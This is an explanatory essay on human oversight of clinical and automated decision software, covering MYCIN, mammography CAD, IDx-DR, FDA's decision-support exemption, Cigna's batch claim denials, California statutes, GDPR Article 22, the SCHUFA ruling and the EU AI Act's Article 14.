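Some automatic safeguards fall outside the standard. In a 2020 amendment, IEC gives the example of a pump that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. The pump is a physiologic closed-loop system if it also restarts the infusion by itself, but not if it only stops and leaves someone else to decide whether to restart the drug. The amendment also requires devices to be able to log the target, the controller's output and the patient measurements it uses, so that people can later analyse how the system performed.

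FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers automation's effects on the operator in more detail. FDA warns that a user's role can change from active to passive, and lists complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill as possible results. Bainbridge had described most of these problems in industrial plants 40 years earlier.

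A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. If a patient's blood pressure keeps falling and a pump keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports it, the pressure on the monitor stays normal and no alarm sounds. Without the automatic adjustment, a nurse would have seen the pressure fall or noticed that the patient needed more of the drug. FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

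FDA also asks manufacturers to plan for what happens when automatic control stops. If a sensor becomes disconnected, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the user. The user then needs to know why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. Manufacturers should consider how long users will take to react and verify that they can perform the task. Safety engineers treat an operator's response to an alarm similarly, although FDA sets no maximum failure rate for the user.

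### Software as an adviser

Early decision-support software could not act directly on patients. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on severe infections. A doctor answered questions at a terminal, and MYCIN applied several hundred if-then rules to suggest the likely bacteria and recommend antibiotics. The doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion.

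Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number that expressed how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them like this:

0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had chosen them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN never entered routine use, but the test shows that poor advice was not the reason its developers kept the doctor in charge. MYCIN was a consultant to a doctor who supplied the facts and wrote the prescription, so nobody needed a special phrase for the human's involvement.

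Some researchers nevertheless thought this arrangement gave doctors too little to do. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie criticised programs that took in a doctor's findings and returned a diagnosis while the doctor waited. They wanted doctors to steer the program and use the parts that helped.

### Alerts that clinicians override

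In alert systems, the clinician acts first, for example by ordering a drug, and the software then checks that action. Clement McDonald (1976) tested an early version in *Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man*. Nine doctors responded to 51 per cent of the events that called for action when they received computer reminders, and to 22 per cent when they did not. McDonald attributed the lapses to the amount of information doctors had to process, which suggested that software could help by flagging what they missed.

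Alerts multiplied as hospitals installed electronic prescribing. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts.

A clinician may be right to override an alert, for example because the patient has taken the flagged drugs together safely for years or because the clinician already plans to monitor the risk. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53 per cent of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 92 per cent for allergy alerts to 12 per cent for alerts about doses in patients with kidney problems.

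Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, describes one result in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013 a doctor at the university's hospital meant to order one antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old but entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams, which turned the order into 38½ tablets. The doctor dismissed the software's overdose alert, and a pharmacist dismissed another. A robot packed the tablets. A nurse scanned them, saw that they matched the order and gave them to the patient, who had a seizure but survived.

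Three people had to act before the overdose could reach the patient, so by the usual definition a human was in the loop at every stage. But their checks were not independent. The pharmacist saw that a doctor had placed the order, and the nurse's scanner compared the tablets with the same mistaken order. Pharmacists at the hospital were also receiving alerts on nearly half of all orders, so they had little reason to treat this order as exceptional.

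### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. The software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. Radiologists were supposed to read the images first, then display the marks and look again. The software was therefore a second reader, and the radiologist made the final decision.

Tests with selected images suggested that CAD could help radiologists find more cancers but could also cause more false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 past mammograms originally read as negative at screening, including 31 from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, 19 radiologists identified the cancers in 42.1 per cent of readings, up from 32.2 per cent, but they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the women without cancer, up from 16.9 per cent.

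Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, at about 4 in 1,000 women. If the same changes applied to 10,000 of these women, CAD would find about four more cancers and cause about 700 more unnecessary recalls. The test images were unusually difficult, so these figures are not predictions, but they show why software may look much better on a test set rich in cancers than in a clinic.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread before researchers had settled whether it improved breast cancer screening. Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) says that few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to pay for it. By 2012 radiologists were using CAD with digital images for 83 per cent of screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* quotes a 2008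 review of ten studies, which found that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection.

A study by Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) covered more than 625,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read at 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for nearly 500,000 of them. They found about four cancers per 1,000 women whether or not they used it, and CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy. It led to more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer, but researchers have not established that finding more of these cases helps women.

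The study also examined 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. They detected 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Lehman suggested that they may have come to depend on the software and ignored suspicious areas that it had not marked. That would be automation bias, but the study did not observe how they read the images. It also did not assign mammograms to CAD at random, so differences between the women or the clinics could explain part of the gap.

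Another problem was the number of false marks, about three per screening test according to Group Health Research Institute. For every 1,000 women, a radiologist would have to dismiss about 3,000 false marks while looking for roughly four cancers, some of which the software had not marked. Dismissing a mark would therefore nearly always be correct, even for a radiologist who did it routinely.

With CAD, a radiologist looked at every case and could reject any of the software's suggestions. Hospitals now offer the same kind of expert review as reassurance about AI. In practice, radiologists using CAD were no more accurate than radiologists working alone. The software was much weaker than current AI, so this result does not predict how newer products will perform. It does mean that studies of the software, or of readers in a laboratory, cannot replace studies of the two working together in a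 clinic.

### IDx-DR and the reader who was no longer there

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI that could make a diagnostic assessment without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and IDx-DR was meant to make the test available at their regular doctor's office.

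*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the authorisation. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. Existing staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the pictures after four hours of training. The software flagged unusable images within seconds. It then reported whether the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which a specialist should examine them.

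Specialist photographers took separate, more detailed images of the same patients. Three expert readers graded the main set without seeing the software's results, and the majority decided the grade. The researchers could compare the two methods in 819 people.

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software reported none | 25 | 556 |

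The software detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without it (its specificity). Both figures come from a statistical model, and the specificity figure corrects for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients. Even if the software had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a complete expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, still above the 75 per cent that the trial had to rule out.

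An eye specialist examines anyone the software refers, so a human would be in the loop before any of the 65 people with false alarms were treated. The 25 people with missed disease would be told to come back for screening in a year, and no one would check their negative results.

A clinician looking at the retina might also have noticed other conditions. The software did not flag 13 people with signs that can accompany macular degeneration or six with a possible sign of glaucoma, neither of which it was designed to detect. But an ophthalmologist would not necessarily have caught more retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33 to 73 per cent of cases, judged by the same grading standard.

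Removing the clinician also left open who would be responsible for a mistake, since clinicians who only order the test have no reading of their own to defend. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, and calls this exceptional.

IDx-DR is now sold as LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of one of its competitors, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

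### When the phrase entered clinical AI

When every medical product needed a clinician to interpret its output, calling one "human in the loop" conveyed little. The phrase became a useful distinction once the FDA had authorised a product that did not need a clinician's interpretation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* draws this contrast when it describes IDx-DR and similar systems as moving the clinician "out of the inference loop".

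The phrase had reached health research a little earlier, in its machine-learning sense. Andreas Holzinger's *Interactive Machine Learning for Health Informatics* (2016) asked in its subtitle when "we need the human-in-the-loop". Holzinger used the phrase mainly for experts who help an algorithm learn, for instance when there are too few examples of a rare disease.

By 2019 researchers were also using "human in the loop" to describe clinicians and AI making diagnoses together. *Human–Machine Partnership with Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Diagnosis*, by Bhavik Patel and colleagues, used the term this way in a study of radiologists and software detecting pneumonia. The same year, in *High-Performance Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol compared medical AI with self-driving cars and doubted that it would ever work without human backup.

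These examples suggest that the clinical sense became common from about 2019, although they do not measure how often writers used it. The timing fits the explanation that autonomous products created a need for the label, but IDx-DR was probably not the only cause. Debates about self-driving cars and weapons had already made the phrase familiar, and machine-learning researchers brought it with them when they began to work on medical images.

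People have since applied the term "human in the loop" to older arrangements. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by contrast with fully automated AI and applies it to drug discovery, patient monitoring and software that helps radiologists read mammograms. The review concludes that people and AI together outperform either alone. It did not pool results or follow a standard method for extracting them, and it covers studies from 2018 onwards, after the main research on CAD.

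## The US test of independent review, 2016 to 2026

In US law, a clinician's ability to check software can replace a check by FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 allowed this by removing some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The maker of a device may have to show FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it, but a developer who concludes that its software is not a device can sell it without asking FDA.

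The exemption depends on independent review, meaning a clinician can examine the basis of a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

### The four criteria

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, decision support is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria, given here in shortened form:

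1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
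4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that "it is not the intent" that they rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes the thyroid software from the earlier example because it analyses ultrasound images. The software would be a device even if the endocrinologist carefully reviewed every result. The test of independent review therefore makes no difference to AI that analyses scans, although hospitals often describe such AI as having a human in the loop. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify.

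The line between information and a pattern is less clear. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, treats a single laboratory glucose result as information and the readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. FDA recognises that many cases lie between the two. In its examples, it counts hourly measurements of oxygen and heart rate as a pattern but allows software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry.

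The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals. If the same program gives its recommendations to patients, it is a device.

Congress also let the health secretary return exempt software to FDA control if its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must consider several factors, including whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice, and must publish the proposed change and allow at least 30 days for comment.

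### What the software must disclose

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, the intended user and the patients it is for
- the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies
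- for each patient, the facts that bear on the recommendation and anything missing or unexpected in the data

FDA expects this even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. It also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the most useful information first.

Two of FDA's examples show how much depends on these disclosures. Both programs search a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated, then rank the approved treatments. In both, the decision is not urgent and the clinician knows which facts the software used.

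| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Provided | Not provided |
| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the product labelling | Provided | Not provided |
| Status | Not a device | Device |

An oncologist using the first program can open the closest study and see, for instance, that its patients were much younger than their own patient. A psychiatrist using the second program sees a ranking but can't trace it to the evidence.

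Good test results do not make up for a missing explanation. In another example, a developer has trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, and reports a summary of its performance. FDA still considers the software a device because it does not show which parts of the record it uses or which facts most influenced the recommendation, and because the developer gives too little detail for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

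### Why urgent uses fail

FDA interprets the fourth criterion as excluding software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

The guidance includes pairs of programs that do nearly the same thing. FDA does not intend to regulate the programs in the left-hand column but continues to oversee those in the middle column.

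| Not a focus of oversight | Remains under oversight | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| The same prediction | Adds genetic data with no established relevance | Quality of the inputs |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
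| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency and type of data |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Use of an image |

In the first pair, if the software reports that a patient has a raised long-term risk, the doctor can check the blood pressure reading, repeat the blood test, read how the developer tested the formula and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, the doctor has to decide at once whether to send the patient to hospital. FDA regulates the 24-hour program because the doctor has less chance to catch a mistake. This applies even if both programs use the same inputs and provide equally good explanations, and even if the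 24-hour prediction is more accurate.

Safety engineers similarly give no credit for an alarm response that an operator has no time to complete. But they compare the minutes available with the minutes needed, whereas FDA gives no threshold. The agency regards software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, without saying how far ahead the prediction extends. Developers whose software works over several days have to guess whether FDA will consider it time-critical.

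FDA has also changed where it considers urgency in the test. In its 2019 draft, it distinguished software that "drives" a clinical decision from software that "informs" one. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that FDA abandoned this approach in the final guidance of September 2022 and excluded time-critical software under the third criterion instead. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, FDA considered urgency when deciding whether software informed clinicians' judgement or replaced it.

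On 6 January 2026 FDA issued a new version that considered urgency under the fourth criterion, but National Law Review pointed out that a reference to it remained under the third. FDA removed that reference in its version of 29 January. Urgency fits better under the fourth criterion, because urgent advice can still support a clinician's judgement, but the clinician needs time to review it.

### One recommendation instead of a list

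In 2022 FDA also objected to software that gave a clinician only one answer. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that a single, specific output may cause automation bias, whereas a list of options would leave the clinician something to consider.

Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and the long-term cardiovascular prediction.

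FDA calls this enforcement discretion. The exemption Congress wrote does not cover such software, so its developer depends on a policy that FDA could change.

A rule that always required a list of options would encourage developers to add treatments that no competent clinician would choose, and reading those would not make anyone's review more independent. But without such a rule, the software or its developer first has to determine that only one option is appropriate. The clinician most needs to see the option that the software left out when that judgement is wrong. FDA says that a professional should review, revise and finalise several of these outputs, and so assumes that the professional will think of the missing option unprompted.

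Extra time does not guarantee a good review either. In the Danish thyroid trial, unhurried participants gave up correct judgements after seeing the software's output.

### Being able to review and actually reviewing

To meet the fourth criterion, software must be intended to let clinicians review its recommendations, and its developer must not intend clinicians to rely primarily on it. The criterion does not require evidence that clinicians do review the recommendations or notice the wrong ones.

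If the oncologists at one hospital accepted every recommendation from the cancer drug program within seconds and never opened a study, the program would still meet the criterion, because it gives them what they need to review the recommendations independently. If the developer removed the study reports, the program would become a device, even though these oncologists would use it the same way.

FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether they meet the criterion. Such a test could show that clinicians can find and understand the explanation. FDA does not ask how often clinicians reject a wrong recommendation in routine work, and it sets no minimum rate.

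FDA expects more evidence about users when software is a device. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop equipment such as automatic drug pumps, it asks manufacturers to verify that users can take over when automatic control stops. FDA exempts some decision support from examination because clinicians review its output, but nobody has to measure that review.

One argument for not measuring whether doctors review the software's output critically is that doctors have long used textbooks and guidelines, and publishers do not have to prove that doctors read those critically. Software that finds and displays the relevant guideline does much the same job. The comparison is weaker for a program that ranks treatments for a particular patient, because the doctor has to reconstruct how the program got from the evidence to the ranking.

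### Too strict or too loose

Most of the published legal criticism of FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it went too far. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found that FDA had significantly narrowed the exemption since its 2019 draft, so some software that had seemed exempt no longer was. Ropes & Gray considered part of FDA's reading narrower than Congress had intended. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected that excluding time-critical decisions had no basis in the statute and restricted both developers and the doctors who use their products.

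The statute gives some support to each side. The exemption does not mention time, and Thompson's argument depends on that omission. But software hardly enables a review if the clinician has no time for one, and Congress told the health secretary to consider whether there was a reasonable opportunity for review. Thompson's side could reply that Congress left those words out of the exemption itself and put them in the procedure for bringing exempt software back under regulation, which requires a published finding and public comment.

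FDA described its 2026 revision as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026). The revision partly addressed critics' objections by tolerating software that gives a single recommendation, but it kept urgent uses outside the exemption. National Law Review warned that FDA might consider many health care settings time-critical.

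An argument that the test is too loose comes from the wider debate about clinical AI. Mia Bonta, a member of the California Assembly, argued in support of AB 1979, a bill on the subject, that "having a human-in-the-loop is not a panacea" (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 per cent when they had support from a systematically biased model, even though they were free to disagree with it.

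Bonta was not discussing FDA's exemption, and tests of a deliberately biased model cannot measure how often real products mislead people. FDA could also answer that its recommended disclosures would help clinicians spot a biased model. That answer works only if clinicians read the disclosures and can apply them to the individual patient, an assumption built into the fourth criterion.

### Insurers' denials and California's SB 1120

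Some laws require a human to make the decision. US insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to review the case first. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, carried out this duty.

Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

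One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against such refusals.

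Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

By the usual definition, these doctors were in the loop because the refusals went out under their signatures. California already reserved such decisions for doctors and other qualified professionals, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1120*, an analysis of the bill that later tightened the rules. But reserving a decision for a professional does not settle how much work that professional has to do.

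The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, goes further by prohibiting insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and must do so "by reviewing and considering" the requesting clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

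The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a simple matching list like Cigna's would be covered. It also applies to reviews done after treatment. A doctor who never opens the file cannot have considered the patient's history, so refusals like those ProPublica described would appear to break the law.

Enforcing it may be harder. SB 1120 keeps the existing maximum times for decisions made before or during treatment (five business days in most cases, 72 hours in urgent ones) but sets no minimum. It does not specify what record reviewers must leave to show they considered the three things. Regulators can inspect the software, and insurers may have detailed figures on how quickly their doctors work, as Cigna did in its monthly scorecards.

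A doctor might also spend several minutes on a case and still defer to the software. This automation bias remains possible because SB 1120 does not stop a program from recommending a refusal. Patients' appeals are unlikely to correct many of the resulting errors. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* quotes the bill's author, Josh Becker, as saying that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed against fewer than 0.2 per cent of them.

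### What other state laws mean by review

Other states use the word "review" without fully defining it, though Arizona comes close. Since July 2026 it has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. "Individually" seems to rule out signing denials in batches, but the law does not say how thorough each review must be. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, Washington's SB 5395 bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when they decide on requests for care in advance, and leaves the final decision to a licensed or qualified professional.

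Laws on treatment are no more precise. Illinois requires a licensed professional to review and approve treatment plans that AI generates for therapy. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, and refers them to the state medical board's standards for medical records. California's AB 3030 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a clinical message, unless a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law does not define those words either, so a clinic could claim the exemption after a clinician skims a draft for a few seconds.

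California considered a stricter rule for clinical decisions in 2026. According to the California Assembly's spring summary (*AB 1979*, 2026), Bonta's AB 1979 would have required clinics and hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support. They would also have had to ensure that a professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. Opponents, including hospital groups and software companies, argued that the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them.

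In July the Senate removed the ban on decisions based solely on software and changed the duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 30 September. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. A hospital whose doctors approved everything unread would have broken the law under the spring wording, but may comply with the final version if it has taken reasonable steps to leave them free to judge for themselves. This brought California close to the federal test, which also protects the opportunity to review. The law defines a clinical decision support system, but not independent judgement.

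AB 1979 also prohibits clinics and hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, which appears to rule out arrangements like Utah's prescribing pilots. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does SB 503, a companion law on biased software. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, SB 503 requires developers to tell clinics and hospitals about a system's intended uses, its training data and how they evaluated it. FDA recommends similar disclosures for the federal exemption, but they are meant for the clinician who uses the software rather than the organisation that deploys it.

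A clinician who can disagree with the software may still have reasons not to, especially if their employer bought it and wants staff to use it. Another California bill, AB 2575, addressed this problem. The version in California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) would have required clinics and hospitals to notify staff that they could override the software if they judged this right for the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the bill also included protection against retaliation and would have limited the use of a clinician's failure to override the AI as a defence against liability. Newsom vetoed it the day he signed AB 1979, objecting that it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards.

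## European and UK law on human oversight, 2016 to 2026

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people rights when no human took part in a decision about them. US law, by contrast, exempts some software from regulation because a clinician can review its advice.

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

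An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, so a human becomes involved only after the software has decided.

The limits are tighter for health data. If a hospital used the thyroid software to deny patients biopsies with no human involved, it would probably need each patient's explicit consent, or a law allowing the practice for reasons of substantial public interest.

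In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an organisation escape the article by having an employee click "approve" on every result. They wanted oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, and when the EU's highest court dealt with a related problem, it focused on the software's influence instead of the human's competence.

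### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

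In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence. The German court hearing the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. The score therefore played "a determining role", and the EU court ruled that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

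The ruling also undermines purely nominal human checks. By the court's reasoning, if an employee reviews a score before a refusal but nearly always follows it, the decision took place when the computer produced the score, without human involvement. The employee's later signature does not change how the law classifies the decision. If a European insurer worked as ProPublica reported that Cigna did, with doctors signing refusals in batches, a court could treat the algorithm's flag as the decision.

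This is an inference, since the court did not discuss a nominal reviewer when it interpreted "decision". The case also involved two separate organisations. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker for a hospital that runs the software and employs the clinician, because the hospital can be asked to explain both.

The court also did not say how strongly someone must rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. An endocrinologist might agree with the thyroid software in 95 per cent of cases because it is usually right, or because they have stopped looking at the images. A court that considered only the rate of agreement would treat a careful clinician with accurate software as if they were absent. It would also need evidence of how the clinician reached their conclusions.

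### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. The new rules, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone no longer exempts a decision from the rules.

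The Act does not define "meaningful", but it names one factor people must consider, which is how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of things such as someone's health or behaviour). Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count.

The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A doctor who could open every file but approves 50 refusals in ten seconds has had that opportunity, so the decisions would not be entirely automated under this test. They probably would be under the general test, because the doctor's involvement was not meaningful. FDA's test of independent review also requires only an opportunity to review.

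In other respects the Act relaxes the law. Most automated decisions no longer need to fall under one of the three exceptions, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a significant decision that uses any health data still needs explicit consent, or a combination of legal grounds that includes substantial public interest, so British hospitals can automate refusals much less freely than banks can.

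The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published updated draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The ICO's earlier guidance on AI explains its expectations of reviewers more fully. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation instead of just applying it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

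LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that London's local government technology office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It also points out that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated under this law, and that review may be required even when the decision isn't solely automated. A hospital that keeps a clinician involved therefore avoids some restrictions but may still have to show that the clinician's review is adequate.

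### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Data protection law governs how an organisation reaches a decision about an individual. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system and the people who oversee it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes medical software that an outside body must assess under EU device law. Most software that helps diagnose patients falls into that group. In the Act, the developer is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer".

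The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. In that role, it resembles training and instructions for medical devices, which come last in the order of risk controls. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

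The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example with the thyroid software |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that it is unreliable for a rare type of nodule, and notice if its grades shift after an update |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | Examine the image again before accepting a red warning |
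| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" is a probability of cancer or a score on some other scale |
| (d) | Decide in a particular case not to use it, or set its result aside | Grade the nodule without it, or cancel a biopsy it has booked |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Suspend automatic bookings without losing track of the patients already waiting |

Clause (e) matters more for some devices than for others. A draft report does nothing until someone uses it, so there is little to stop. Switching off a pump that supports a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient, so a safe stop might mean continuing at a preset rate. Someone who can only stop a system is a trivial monitor by Chiodo and colleagues' test. Clause (d) requires more, at least where reversing a result means replacing it with another.

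None of the five clauses requires a human to approve each result. A clinic could still comply if it let the thyroid software book biopsies while staff watched the list and cancelled the wrong ones, an arrangement called human-on-the-loop. A monthly audit alone would be harder to defend, because nobody could set aside a result before it affected the patient. But the Act requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a low-risk task needs less oversight.

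### What falls to the hospital

The provider must decide on the oversight measures before selling the system. The provider can build them in, for example with a screen that shows the image beside the grade, or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as a rule that a specialist reviews certain results.

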